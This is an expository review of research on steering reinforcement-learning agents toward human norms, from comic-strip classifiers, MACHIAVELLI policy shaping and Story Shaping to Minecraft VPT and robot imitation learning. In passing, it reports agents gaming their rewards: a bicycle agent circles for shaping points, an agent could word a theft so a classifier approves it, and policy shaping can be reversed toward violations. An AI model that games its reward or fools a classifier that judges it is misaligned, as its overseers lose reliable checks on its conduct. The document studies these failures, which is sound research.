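In Playground World the agent is a child getting ready for a team game. It has to collect and put on its kit, join the team meeting and go out to play. It can also help or interrupt its teammates, but it doesn't need to do either. All four agents learned to collect the full task reward. About 40% of the actions GG-pos and GG-shaped took counted as proper, while the baseline agent learned that such actions were unnecessary.

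In Superhero World the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can beat the informant and shoot the robbers, or take the longer route of winning the informant over and persuading the robbers to surrender. All the agents again earned the maximum task reward, but the baseline agent more often took the violent route. GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful one almost every time, and GG-shaped took it more often than not.

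Clerk World is a post office where the agent has to find and stamp forms. It can also help customers and a co-worker, but each time it does, it loses the reward for one form. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone, as one would expect from their formulas, since helping earns no task reward for them to multiply. GG-shaped helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the best task score.

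The results show that a classifier can change what an agent does, and that changing the agent's choices can produce helpful behaviour when changing its reward does not. They are weaker evidence that the agents behaved well. The abstract describes the policies as "perceived as being more normative", but nobody outside the team rated the agents' behaviour. Crowd workers only wrote descriptions, and the researchers decided which actions counted as proper.

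Their rule for doing so was also crude. Outside Superhero World, they counted an action as proper if it was neither on the shortest route to the goal nor a cause of failure. Taken literally, this rule counts making fun of a teammate, or just looking around, as proper. That might explain why GG-pos scored 40% in Playground World, even though its formula gives it no incentive to help anybody.

### What the classifier got wrong

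The researchers published the classifier's average scores for every action in the three worlds, after rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the improper score from the proper one shows which way it leaned:

| Action | Proper | Improper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| Pay attention in the meeting | 0.331 | 0.208 | 0.123 |
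| Ignore the meeting | 0.320 | 0.190 | 0.130 |
| Persuade robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

The classifier rated ignoring the meeting slightly above paying attention to it, and shooting the robbers above persuading them to surrender. It also rated walking in any compass direction as improper. The researchers designed Playground World to resemble the comic, so it should have been the easiest of the three, but the classifier rated annoying teammates nearly as highly as helping them.

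These errors affect what the agents do. When the actor's score is positive, GG-shaped lowers the odds of any action the classifier rates as improper, which can discourage the walking a postal clerk must do to find forms. Some of the score it lost in Clerk World may therefore be unrelated to kindness. Al Nahian and colleagues note that a fall in its task score late in training did not coincide with an increase in proper actions.

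They also trained a GG-mix agent three times on the same task in Superhero World, changing only the wording of the descriptions each time. With two of the wordings, it strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the third, where the classifier had misclassified some descriptions, it learned a mixture of peaceful and violent actions.

If the classifier gives a bad action a high score, training will teach the agent to take it, as happened with Quixote's agent, which kept showing Sally the gun. The agent in these experiments could not choose how to describe its actions, but an agent that wrote its own descriptions could learn to word a theft so that it sounded like something Gallant would do.

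Better wording would not solve everything, because a sentence often leaves out the circumstances that make an action right or wrong. The classifier rated "take money" almost as highly as helping teammates, but whether taking money is proper depends on whose it is. A sentence can also contain both good and bad behaviour. In an example from the 2025 paper, a boy says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera was wrong and admitting it was right, and according to the paper, its classifier struggles with such cases.

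### Whose manners?

Even a perfect classifier would have learned only the manners of one society at one time. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that the comic reflects American norms, and the 2021 paper warns that behaviour once considered normal may not be so now, which is partly why the corpus starts in 1995 and not 1946. The comic's lessons are also disputed within the United States, according to Troy Media's *Nearly 80 years after its creation, Goofus and Gallant still spark debate*. The researchers respond that another society could train a classifier on its own examples and use it with the same agent. This would work technically, but they admit that suitable collections of examples are uncommon.

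People within a society also disagree about its lessons. For the 2025 corpus, Al Nahian and colleagues asked 150 crowd workers, all from English-speaking countries, to choose which of 27 principles each panel upheld or violated. Three people looked at each panel. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most people can probably see that Goofus is misbehaving, but they disagree about what he is doing wrong. This matters when an agent meets a new situation, because the reason an action was wrong determines which other actions are wrong.

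The researchers dealt with the disagreement by having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, choose the principles. Human reviewers then accepted at least one of its two choices for 93% of the panels they checked, and both choices for 61%. Reviewers might accept a suggestion they wouldn't have thought of themselves, so these results don't show that people agree with one another.

Stories with less obvious lessons leave more room for disagreement. Wu and Piper also used language models that convert sentences into vectors to measure how similar in meaning the human-written morals in their study were. Morals for the same story by readers of different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average was only 0.011 higher for readers of the same language, a difference that was not quite significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis (p = 0.054) but was significant in a regression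 in the appendix (p = 0.005).

Two readers from the same country differed almost as much as two readers from different ones. When asked to choose between morals, people mostly preferred one written for the story in question, and only slightly preferred morals from their own culture. Wu and Piper warn against drawing general conclusions about cultures from this, since they had one story per country and three readers for each story in each language. People may also agree more about whether a boy should share his toys than about the lesson of a novel. But Wu and Piper's results suggest that training a separate classifier for each country would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

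An agent can instead learn from the particular person it works for. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* presents HuMAL, a method that learns an individual's values from a small amount of feedback while the agent plays. Sagar's *Patronus* keeps policy shaping but replaces the single score for propriety with five, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. People can then weight loyalty and fairness differently, for example, though somebody still has to decide what counts as disloyal.

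### From three worlds to 134 games

Much larger tests followed the three small worlds. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels showing which actions are morally good or bad. In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, which has 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover deception, killing, stealing and other violations, as well as attempts to gain power. HuMAL's developers tested it on Jiminy Cricket. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ten of the MACHIAVELLI games to test a newer form of policy shaping.

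They first train an agent to score as many points as possible, and only afterwards add classifiers for particular kinds of wrongdoing. These learned from MACHIAVELLI's own training games, so they have much less of a leap to make than a classifier trained on a comic, and they are right about 89% of the time on average. Instead of multiplying scores, the method takes a weighted average of two sets of probabilities:

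probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifiers' probability

At α = 0 the agent plays as it learned to, and at α = 1 it follows only the classifiers. If the agent would choose violence 62% of the time and the classifiers' probability for it is 10%, then at α = 0.5 the agent chooses violence 36% of the time. The method avoids the flaw in GG-shaped's formula because probabilities are never negative.

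| Agent | Game points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Pan's team developed the artificial conscience, a classifier that penalises harmful actions during training. It removed most of the extra violations and lowered the score by only two points. Policy shaping after training reduced violations slightly further, but at α = 0.5 the agent lost nearly half its points, and at α = 1 it did no better at the games than random play.

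The comparison is a little unfair to policy shaping, because those two rows are averages over agents that each steered away from one kind of wrongdoing. The effect on the targeted kind was much larger. Killing, for example, fell from 162 to 50 at α = 1. Policy shaping also works on an agent that is already trained, whereas adding a conscience requires retraining, which takes several hours for each game.

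It can also push an agent towards bad behaviour. Mujtaba and colleagues undid the effects of the conscience by steering the trained agent towards the behaviour it had learned to avoid. Al Nahian and colleagues had warned of this risk in their own agents in 2021, since reversing the sign of the classifier's output would reward an agent for behaving like Goofus.

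## Story Shaping: rewarding an agent for matching a single story

Peng and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed Story Shaping, which needs only one story, and that story can be a single sentence. A program works out what is true in the story's world, and the agent earns extra reward for making the same things true in its own world. By contrast, the classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant* needed hundreds of labelled sentences, and Quixote needed dozens of stories about the same task.

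### A Pop-Tart and a shower

The main example is *9:05*, a text adventure that Adam Cadre released in 2000. The player wakes to a ringing phone and has to get to work. He can leave at once or first change his clothes, shower and eat a Pop-Tart. These extra steps don't affect whether he wins.

Peng and colleagues wrote a one-sentence story in which the narrator eats a Pop-Tart, takes a shower and goes to work. Their program converts the story into a *knowledge graph*, a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model finds each verb and identifies who did the action, to what, and where. For example, it turns "I drink coffee in the kitchen" into the triples (You, DRINK, coffee) and (You, in, kitchen).

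With the verb as a relation, the program doesn't have to infer what drinking does to the coffee. The graph can also record actions that leave no object to describe, such as a character destroying a letter.

The agent builds a second graph, of the game, as it plays. The game describes only what is in front of the player, so the agent needs a memory. After each move, another language model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?", and the answers go into the graph as triples. The program then calculates the agent's reward for that move:

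r′ = r + α × rₛ + β × rₑ

The first term, r, is the game's own reward, which is 5 for arriving at work and nothing before that. The second, rₛ, is the story reward, n × ρ, where n is the number of new triples on this move that also appear in the story's graph and ρ is a fixed reward for each. The third, rₑ, rewards the agent for learning anything new about its world, whether or not it appears in the story. This encourages the agent to explore, since it must find the kitchen before it can eat a Pop-Tart. The designer sets α and β, which weight the two extra rewards. Peng and colleagues do not give the values they used for α, β or ρ.

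Because only new triples count, a second Pop-Tart earns nothing, so the agent doesn't need Quixote's tree to keep it out of loops.

Peng and colleagues deliberately leave the order of events out of the graph, because the agent will discover any real constraints when an attempt in the wrong order fails. The storyteller ate before showering, but the bathroom in *9:05* is next to the bedroom, so the agent may as well shower first. Leaving out the order also makes the learning problem smaller. Four events that can happen in any order would take 64 nodes in Quixote's tree, but there are only 16 combinations of which events have happened.

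### When extra rewards change the best policy

Designers usually add rewards to help an agent learn a task faster, not to change what it finally learns. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Suppose the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds the reward

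F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem holds that any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the other way round. Apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of change is safe in general. Any other extra reward can make the agent learn a worse policy for the original task, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

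In the proof, the shaping reward for each move adds the potential of the state the agent reaches, and the reward for the next move subtracts it. Over a whole attempt, these terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single moves around a loop can still give a reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. In a game that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero for the terms to cancel fully.

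In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets 3 extra points from the designer for every move towards it. Moving forward and then back earns a net 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the 3 points come from a potential, the agent loses them again when it moves back, so the round trip loses 2 points.

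Story Shaping does not have this form. If it did, and having eaten the Pop-Tart had a potential of 1 with a discount factor of 0.95, the agent would gain 0.95 on eating, lose 0.05 on every later move, and lose 1 on arriving at work. After discounting, the losses would exactly cancel the gain, so the best policy would still be to skip breakfast. Peng and colleagues want the agent to eat breakfast, so their reward has to change the best policy.

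The story rewards must be large enough to make up for the delay. At a discount of 0.95, a final reward of 5 is worth 3.49 after 7 steps and 2.20 after 16, a difference of 1.29. Four story rewards of 0.5 each, collected after 3, 6, 9 and 12 steps, add 1.38 to the slower route, bringing it to 3.58 and making it the better one. Four rewards of 0.4 would add only 1.11, and the agent would go straight to work. Peng and colleagues used a discount of 0.9, which reduces the value of delayed rewards more, so each of the four story rewards would have to be about 0.76.

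### What the agents did

Peng and colleagues compared agents trained with a story to the same agents trained without one. They used *9:05* and two games they built, Shopping and See Doctor. The story for Shopping includes getting a coupon and trying on clothes before buying them. In the story for See Doctor, the narrator drinks hot water, takes a shower, goes to the hospital and gets a prescription before buying medicine. They tested each agent 20 times per game.

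| Game | Steps with story | Steps without | Games won (both agents) | Commonsense score with story | Score without | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 16.30 | 7.25 | 100% | 3.90 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Shopping | 12.35 | 6.30 | 100% | 3.70 | 0.90 | 4 |
| See Doctor | 19.15 | 14.30 | 95% | 6.70 | 0.70 | 8 |

The agents with stories took longer but won just as often, so the story rewards did not distract them from the task. The commonsense score is the weakest evidence, although it looks the most impressive, because Peng and colleagues describe it as the total story reward that an agent collects during a test. In *9:05*, an agent gets 2 points for the shower and 2 for the Pop-Tart, the two things in the story. It would get no points for changing its clothes or answering the phone, which most people would also call common sense. The score therefore shows that training worked, much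 as the consistency test did for Quixote.

The claim about common sense depends on human ratings. Peng and colleagues had 30 people, most of them new to text games, read transcripts from both agents and choose the agent that showed more common sense.

| Game | Preferred agent with story | Preferred agent without | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 63.63% | 9.09% | 27.27% |
| Shopping | 66.67% | 8.33% | 25.00% |
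| See Doctor | 53.85% | 23.08% | 23.08% |

Peng and colleagues report that the first two preferences are statistically significant and the third is not. The groups were very small. The percentages for *9:05* match a group of 11, of whom seven chose the agent with the story, one chose the other and three saw no difference. An exact two-sided sign test on seven against one gives p = 0.07, so the significance of that result depends on the choice of test. In all three games, more participants chose the agent with the story than the other agent, which makes a fluke less likely.

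The two agents may have been harder to tell apart in See Doctor. In the survey's example, both players see a doctor before buying medicine, and one also drinks hot water and takes the prescription.

Participants also said which transcript made it easier to understand why the agent acted as it did, and the story made no clear difference. In *9:05*, slightly more of them chose the agent without a story. People who preferred the unshaped agent said its shorter route was easier to follow.

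### A thief, an adventurer, a bum and a thug

A story can also describe how a particular character would act. Peng and colleagues built a fantasy game in which the player has to reach a meadow but is otherwise free to act as they like along the way. They wrote a story for each of four characters and trained one agent on each story. They gave 29 people a character and two transcripts, one from the agent trained on that character's story and one from an agent trained on another character's story, and asked which agent was playing the character.

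| Character | What the story describes | Chose the right agent | Chose the wrong one | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Taking gold from a manor and a sermon hall | 58.06% | 19.35% | 22.58% |
| Adventurer | Arming himself, then taking treasure from a dungeon | 62.50% | 15.62% | 21.88% |
| Thug | Killing a watchmaker who cheated him | 72.73% | 12.12% | 15.15% |
| Bum | Taking the donations from the town square | 64.71% | 23.53% | 11.76% |

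All four agents reached the meadow every time, and all four preferences were significant. This is stronger evidence than the commonsense ratings, since both transcripts came from shaped agents and participants could not succeed by picking the longer one. But the instructions gave participants some help by telling them that, for a thief, they should choose a transcript in which the player steals gold over one in which he fights a dragon.

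The thug was the easiest character to recognise. As with Quixote's bank robber, the formula rewards his crime in the same way as an ordinary action such as showering before work.

Training a new agent for every character is wasteful. *Thespian* (2023), from the same laboratory, trains a single agent to play several characters and take direction about which one to play. *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer in Open-Ended Text Worlds* (2024) combines agents that were each trained for one role. Each agent proposes actions, and the system learns from a few examples which agents' proposals to follow in a new role.

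### Stories by a writer who has never seen the game

The people who wrote these stories knew what the games contained. To test a writer that didn't, Peng and colleagues gave ChatGPT the opening description of a game and asked what it would do before going to work or buying clothes. Its morning routine included a cup of coffee, which *9:05* does not have, and its trip to the mall included a directory of shops, which didn't exist either.

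These mistakes did little harm, because an agent earns nothing for a triple it can never match but still collects the rewards for the others. The agent trained on the mall story ignored the missing directory, examined the clothes, tried them on and paid. All the agents trained on ChatGPT's stories completed their games. In another survey, of 34 people, 71.43% thought the agent with ChatGPT's story showed more common sense in *9:05*, and 14.29% thought the agent without one did. The figures for Shopping were 62.50% and 25.00%.

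The results for the fantasy characters are harder to interpret. The agent playing the adventurer did well, with 83.33% against 16.67%, but the thief's advantage was not significant. Peng and colleagues say they left out the thug because ChatGPT would not write a story for him due to the violence. But their results include a thug and no bum, so the label may be wrong.

This robustness covers only errors where the story mentions something the agent cannot do. If the story mentions something the agent can do but shouldn't, the agent receives a reward for doing it.

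### What the triples leave out

ChatGPT's story for the thief includes a warning to stay away from the dungeon and a magician's workshop, because stealing there could be dangerous. When Peng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to convert the story into triples, it left out the warning and produced two triples, which place the small sack of gold in the sermon hall and the gold bars in the manor. The warning would have been no use in the graph anyway, because the agent earns reward when something becomes true, and obeying a prohibition means keeping something false. A designer could add triples that subtract points, but then the program would have to recognise every way people say "don't".

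Another problem with the two triples is that both were already true before the thief did anything, and neither involves taking the gold. An agent rewarded for matching them would earn its reward by finding the gold, even if it didn't take it.

Leaving out the order of events causes no trouble when the game enforces it, but sometimes the order matters only to people. Nothing in the formula stops an agent from dressing before it showers. In the human-written story, the adventurer collects weapons to defend himself before entering the dungeon. On the game's map, the armoury is close to the start and the dungeon is further on, so an agent would probably visit them in that order regardless of the danger in the story. If the dungeon came first, the agent could take the treasure unarmed and pick up the sword on the way back, for nearly the same reward.

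Triples also omit the conditions under which an action makes sense. In one of ChatGPT's shopping stories, the narrator goes to the bank to withdraw cash if she is short of it. A triple for withdrawing cash can't include that condition, so the agent would earn the reward even if it already had enough cash. The thug attacks the watchmaker because of a swindle, but the agent would earn the same reward for the attack if there had been no swindle.

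The best example is the original *9:05*, which ends by revealing that the player is a burglar who killed the owner of the house the night before, and that the body is under the bed. An agent trained on the story will use the dead man's shower and eat his Pop-Tart, and it will get a perfect commonsense score for doing so.

### Later systems that turn text into rewards

In *Dialogue Shaping*, Zhou, Peng and Riedl (2023) used the same formula for a different purpose, to speed up learning. They had one copy of ChatGPT play a character in a fantasy game and another question it about how to win. The second copy turned what it learned, such as that the player needs a sword to kill a dragon, into a graph for the agent to match. In one game the agent learned the best policy after about 10,000 training steps, compared with about 90,000 without the graph. The story reward doesn't need to change the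 best policy, because the player must get the sword to win anyway. But the researchers had written the answer into the first copy's instructions, so the experiment tests how well dialogue can pass on a hint, not whether ChatGPT can discover one.

Newer systems have the language model write the reward as a computer program. Eureka gives GPT-4 a task description and the code of a simulated environment, trains an agent with the reward program GPT-4 writes, and then asks GPT-4 to improve the program based on the results. According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), these programs beat rewards written by human specialists on 83% of 29 robot tasks. A program can include conditions, penalties and sequences, which Story Shaping's graph cannot represent.

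The tasks usually have goals such as making a robot walk, though, where success is easy to measure. Judging whether a robot did something the way a person would is harder. *RDA* (2026) explains that Eureka revises its programs using only summary numbers for each part of the reward. RDA instead has a model look at what the agent did, which could reveal that it got a good score in an odd way. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes REvolve, which uses human feedback to turn people's implicit knowledge into reward functions. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that generates reward functions from videos of a task.

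Other methods do take the order of events into account. A *reward machine* divides a task into stages, and the agent moves to the next stage and earns a reward when a particular event happens. Like Quixote's tree, it adds the agent's place in the sequence to the agent's state. People used to write these machines by hand. *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o a description and a picture of the task, and GPT-4o writes the machine and the code that detects each event. The agent also receives the instruction for its current stage, so it can reuse what it has learned about picking up a blue key, for example, when a new task requires it.

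The agent solved three long key-and-door puzzles on which every other method tested made no progress. In a game modelled on *Minecraft*, it learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. These results are averages over three training runs. *RLAF* (2025) describes a reward machine that gives 5 points for each stage completed in order and subtracts 1 for an attempt out of order, so the agent has a reason to follow the order even where the environment doesn't enforce it.

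Castanver and colleagues say that well-designed machines leave the best policy for the original task unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets that guarantee from the theorem by using a model that reads images and text to supply the potential. If the model misjudges how close a state is to the goal, the mistake can slow the agent down but cannot change which policy is best. Story Shaping can't have this protection. A story about how to do something is useful only if it changes what the agent does, so a misread story will change it for the worse.

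Since 2025, researchers have also used knowledge graphs to reward language models for their reasoning. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) uses almost the same formula as Story Shaping. The model earns a reward for a correct answer, plus α times the share of triples on the correct graph path that appear in its reasoning. One risk is that the model learns to recite facts from the graph without answering the question. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) guards against this by rewarding the path only when the answer is right, and by capping the path reward at 0.8, compared with 1 for the answer. A similar rule in *9:05* would reward the agent for showering only if it got to work.

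Reasons are hard to express in a reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a framework in which separate judges each evaluate actions against one moral value. Each judge collects the arguments for and against an action that apply in the current situation, works out which ones hold up against the others, and converts the result into a number. The program combines these numbers with the task reward, and the agent receives only the combined number. A judge could take into account that the watchmaker was honest, or that the Pop-Tart belonged to somebody else, if a person had written those arguments down beforehand.

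## Minecraft and robot assembly: human demonstrations followed by practice

The agents that learned from stories began by acting at random, which works in a world as small as Robbery World. When a task needs thousands of exact movements in a row, researchers often have the agent copy demonstrations first and then practise with reinforcement learning, which can improve on the copied behaviour.

In 2022, OpenAI trained an agent on tens of thousands of hours of video of people playing *Minecraft*, then had it practice the game. Robotics researchers have since used the same approach with as few as 20 demonstrations and an hour or two of practice.

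### Sixty attacks on a tree

*Minecraft* players gather materials to make tools, which let them gather better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) set out to train an agent that plays as people do, with a mouse and keyboard and 20 actions a second. Even a player already facing a tree has to attack it for 60 consecutive actions to get one log. An agent that tossed a coin each time to decide whether to attack would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

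People have posted a huge amount of *Minecraft* video online, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. Behaviour cloning needs both the situation and the action, so the researchers had to recover the actions. They paid contractors to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements, then used 1,962 hours of this play to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action at each moment in a stretch of video. On play it had not seen, the model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

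Inferring an action after it happens is much easier than predicting it beforehand. The inverse dynamics model sees the frames before and after the action, so if the inventory appears on the screen, it can infer that the player has just pressed the key that opens it. A policy sees only the frames up to that point and has to predict what the player will want to do next. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well.

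The researchers also tested how much contractor play they needed. They trained several inverse dynamics models on different amounts, used each to label the same videos, and cloned a policy from each set of labels. The policies improved as the amount of play increased to about 100 hours, but hardly improved beyond that. Baker and colleagues say the necessary contractor data cost about $2,000, while recording play on the scale of the online videos would have cost millions.

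The researchers found about 270,000 hours of video by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". They filtered out segments that showed players' faces or channel logos, or that came from other versions of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. After the inverse dynamics model labelled these, they used behavioral cloning to train a policy with half a billion parameters, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

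### What copying achieved

The cloned policy, which had never received a reward, chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks, swam, hunted animals, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks beneath itself. It also made crafting tables, which players need to make most tools. Making one takes a proficient player about 50 seconds, or 970 consecutive actions. The policy made only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and got no further towards making tools. Smaller policies cloned from less than about 5,000 hours of play made no tables.

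More specialised examples helped. When the researchers continued cloning from videos of people starting a new game, the policy made 2.5 times as many tables but showed no new skills. When they used recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house, it made wooden and stone tools, and 213 times as many tables. That would be about 40 tables an hour, far more than the contractors made in ordinary play. Unless the two figures have different baselines, the policy was making tables it had no use for, which can easily happen when an agent copies an action without its purpose.

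### Practising for a diamond pickaxe

For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers chose a harder goal, making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes and have to obtain a long series of items, including logs, planks, a crafting table, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, iron and diamonds. The agent earned a reward for each item, with larger rewards for later ones. It played about 1.3 million games, or roughly 200,000 hours.

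Practice can erase skills that the agent has copied but not yet used. For example, the cloned policy had trained on examples of players smelting iron in furnaces. Early in practice, the agent earns rewards only for things like logs and planks, so training strengthens the behavior that led to those rewards and may erase the ability to smelt before the agent has iron ore and a furnace. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

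To prevent it, the researchers kept a frozen copy of the cloned policy and penalised the agent for drifting away from it. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p is the cloned policy's probability of taking an action and q is the agent's, one form of it adds up the following over all the actions:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Suppose that in some situation the cloned policy chops wood 90% of the time and uses a furnace 10% of the time. If practice lowers the furnace's share to 5%, the penalty is about 0.02. If practice lowers it to 0.1%, the penalty is about 0.37, or 18 times as much. The agent can therefore shift towards whatever earns rewards now, but it incurs a large penalty if it gives up a skill altogether.

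The researchers compared four training runs:

| How the agent started | Result after practice |
|---|---|
| At random | Almost no reward, and never collected logs reliably |
| Cloned from all the videos, with the penalty | Learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but could not smelt iron |
| Cloned from all the videos and then early-game ones, with the penalty | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
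| The same, without the penalty | Stalled after 100,000 games, with only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent was better than people at making the iron pickaxe and about as good at finding diamonds, but much worse at making the diamond pickaxe.

The run from a random start shows that the agent needed the demonstrations, and the run without the penalty shows that an agent can lose the benefit of a good start. But the reward also contained human knowledge, because the researchers had listed the items an agent would need on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They did not report results for an agent rewarded only for the pickaxe.

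Later systems have managed without demonstrations when the game is easier to control. In 2023 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world and practises inside it, collected diamonds without any human data. But it had a simplified set of actions and could break blocks faster than a person, so it didn't have to attack a tree 60 times. Castanyer and colleagues also trained a diamond-mining agent without demonstrations, but in a simpler game than *Minecraft*.

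Learning from video has moved into robotics. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence, which trains general-purpose robot models, published work on how skills in videos of people carry over to robots as the models get larger.

### How small mistakes grow

A robot cannot practise for 200,000 hours, because each attempt takes real time and wears out the equipment. Cloning human demonstrations would reduce the need for practice, but it is often unreliable. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) argues that getting a robot to succeed half the time is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is.

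A robot's mistakes change what it sees next. If it closes its gripper a few millimetres from the right place, something the demonstrator never did, no recording shows what to do next. The robot is then more likely to make another, bigger mistake, which takes it even further from anything in the recordings.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this could get. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1 point, depending on how badly it goes. In the situations that the demonstrator visits, the cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. They proved that its expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

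T² × ε

The two factors of T appear because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may spoil every step that follows, up to T of them.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the policy makes a mistake 1% of the time. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would get one step wrong on average. The bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 wrong steps, which is every step, so it guarantees nothing. If the policy never recovered from its first mistake, it would complete the task without a mistake 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time, and on average it would get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong.

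The bound is more informative when mistakes are rarer. With an error rate of 0.1%, it allows 10 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 40 in a 200-step task. A policy that never recovered would take about 5 wrong steps in the shorter task and 19 in the longer one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

### Asking the expert again

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the examples that the demonstrations lack:

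1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

The expert can share control during step 2. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the mixture as

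πₜ = βₜ × π* + (1 − βₜ) × π̂ₜ

where π* is the expert, π̂ₜ is the policy in round t, and βₜ is the share of the time that the expert is in control. This share usually falls as the policy improves.

Because the policy trains on situations that its own actions lead to, it also learns how to get out of them. After enough rounds, the extra cost is about u × T × ε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the 100-step example, if the expert can always repair a mistake within three steps, the extra cost is about 3 × 100 × 0.01, or 3 wrong steps. It now grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the expert, and it did better than earlier methods in both.

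DAgger is difficult for human experts because they have to state the correct action instead of performing it. Somebody who can fold a shirt may be unable to look at a picture of a half-folded one and say exactly how each joint of a robot's arm should move, because their knowledge is tacit. So in a variant called HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), a person watches the robot and takes over the controls when it goes wrong. The person only has to do the task while the computer records their actions.

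Dylan Foster and colleagues argued in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the T² bound can be too pessimistic. The bound treats the error rate as fixed, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and a policy would depart from the demonstrator at some point in 10% of attempts. The chance that none of 50 complete demonstrations would reveal the difference is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, whether each has 100 steps or 10,000, so training would almost certainly reject that policy. If the task is pass or fail, its length then need not matter.

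This argument assumes that the demonstrator is consistent and that the computer could learn a policy that matches the demonstrator exactly. A person operating a robot by remote control hesitates and does the task a little differently each time, so the guarantee is weaker. Cloning may therefore fail on robots partly because people are inconsistent, and more demonstrations won't necessarily help.

### Twenty demonstrations and an hour or two of practice

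Experiments on real robots can distinguish between some of these explanations. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a system called HIL-SERL to train robot arms to plug in memory cards, assemble an IKEA shelf, fit a timing belt onto pulleys and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower.

The method starts with a reward classifier. A person operates the robot by remote control for around five minutes to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task. The researchers train the classifier to tell the two apart, and the robot earns a reward only when the classifier labels the task finished.

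The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. Next, the robot practices the task while the person watches and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. The program keeps the human demonstrations in one store and the data from practice in another. It adds each correction to both, but adds the robot's own actions only to the practice store. Every training batch takes half its examples from each store, so the human examples keep much more influence than their number would suggest.

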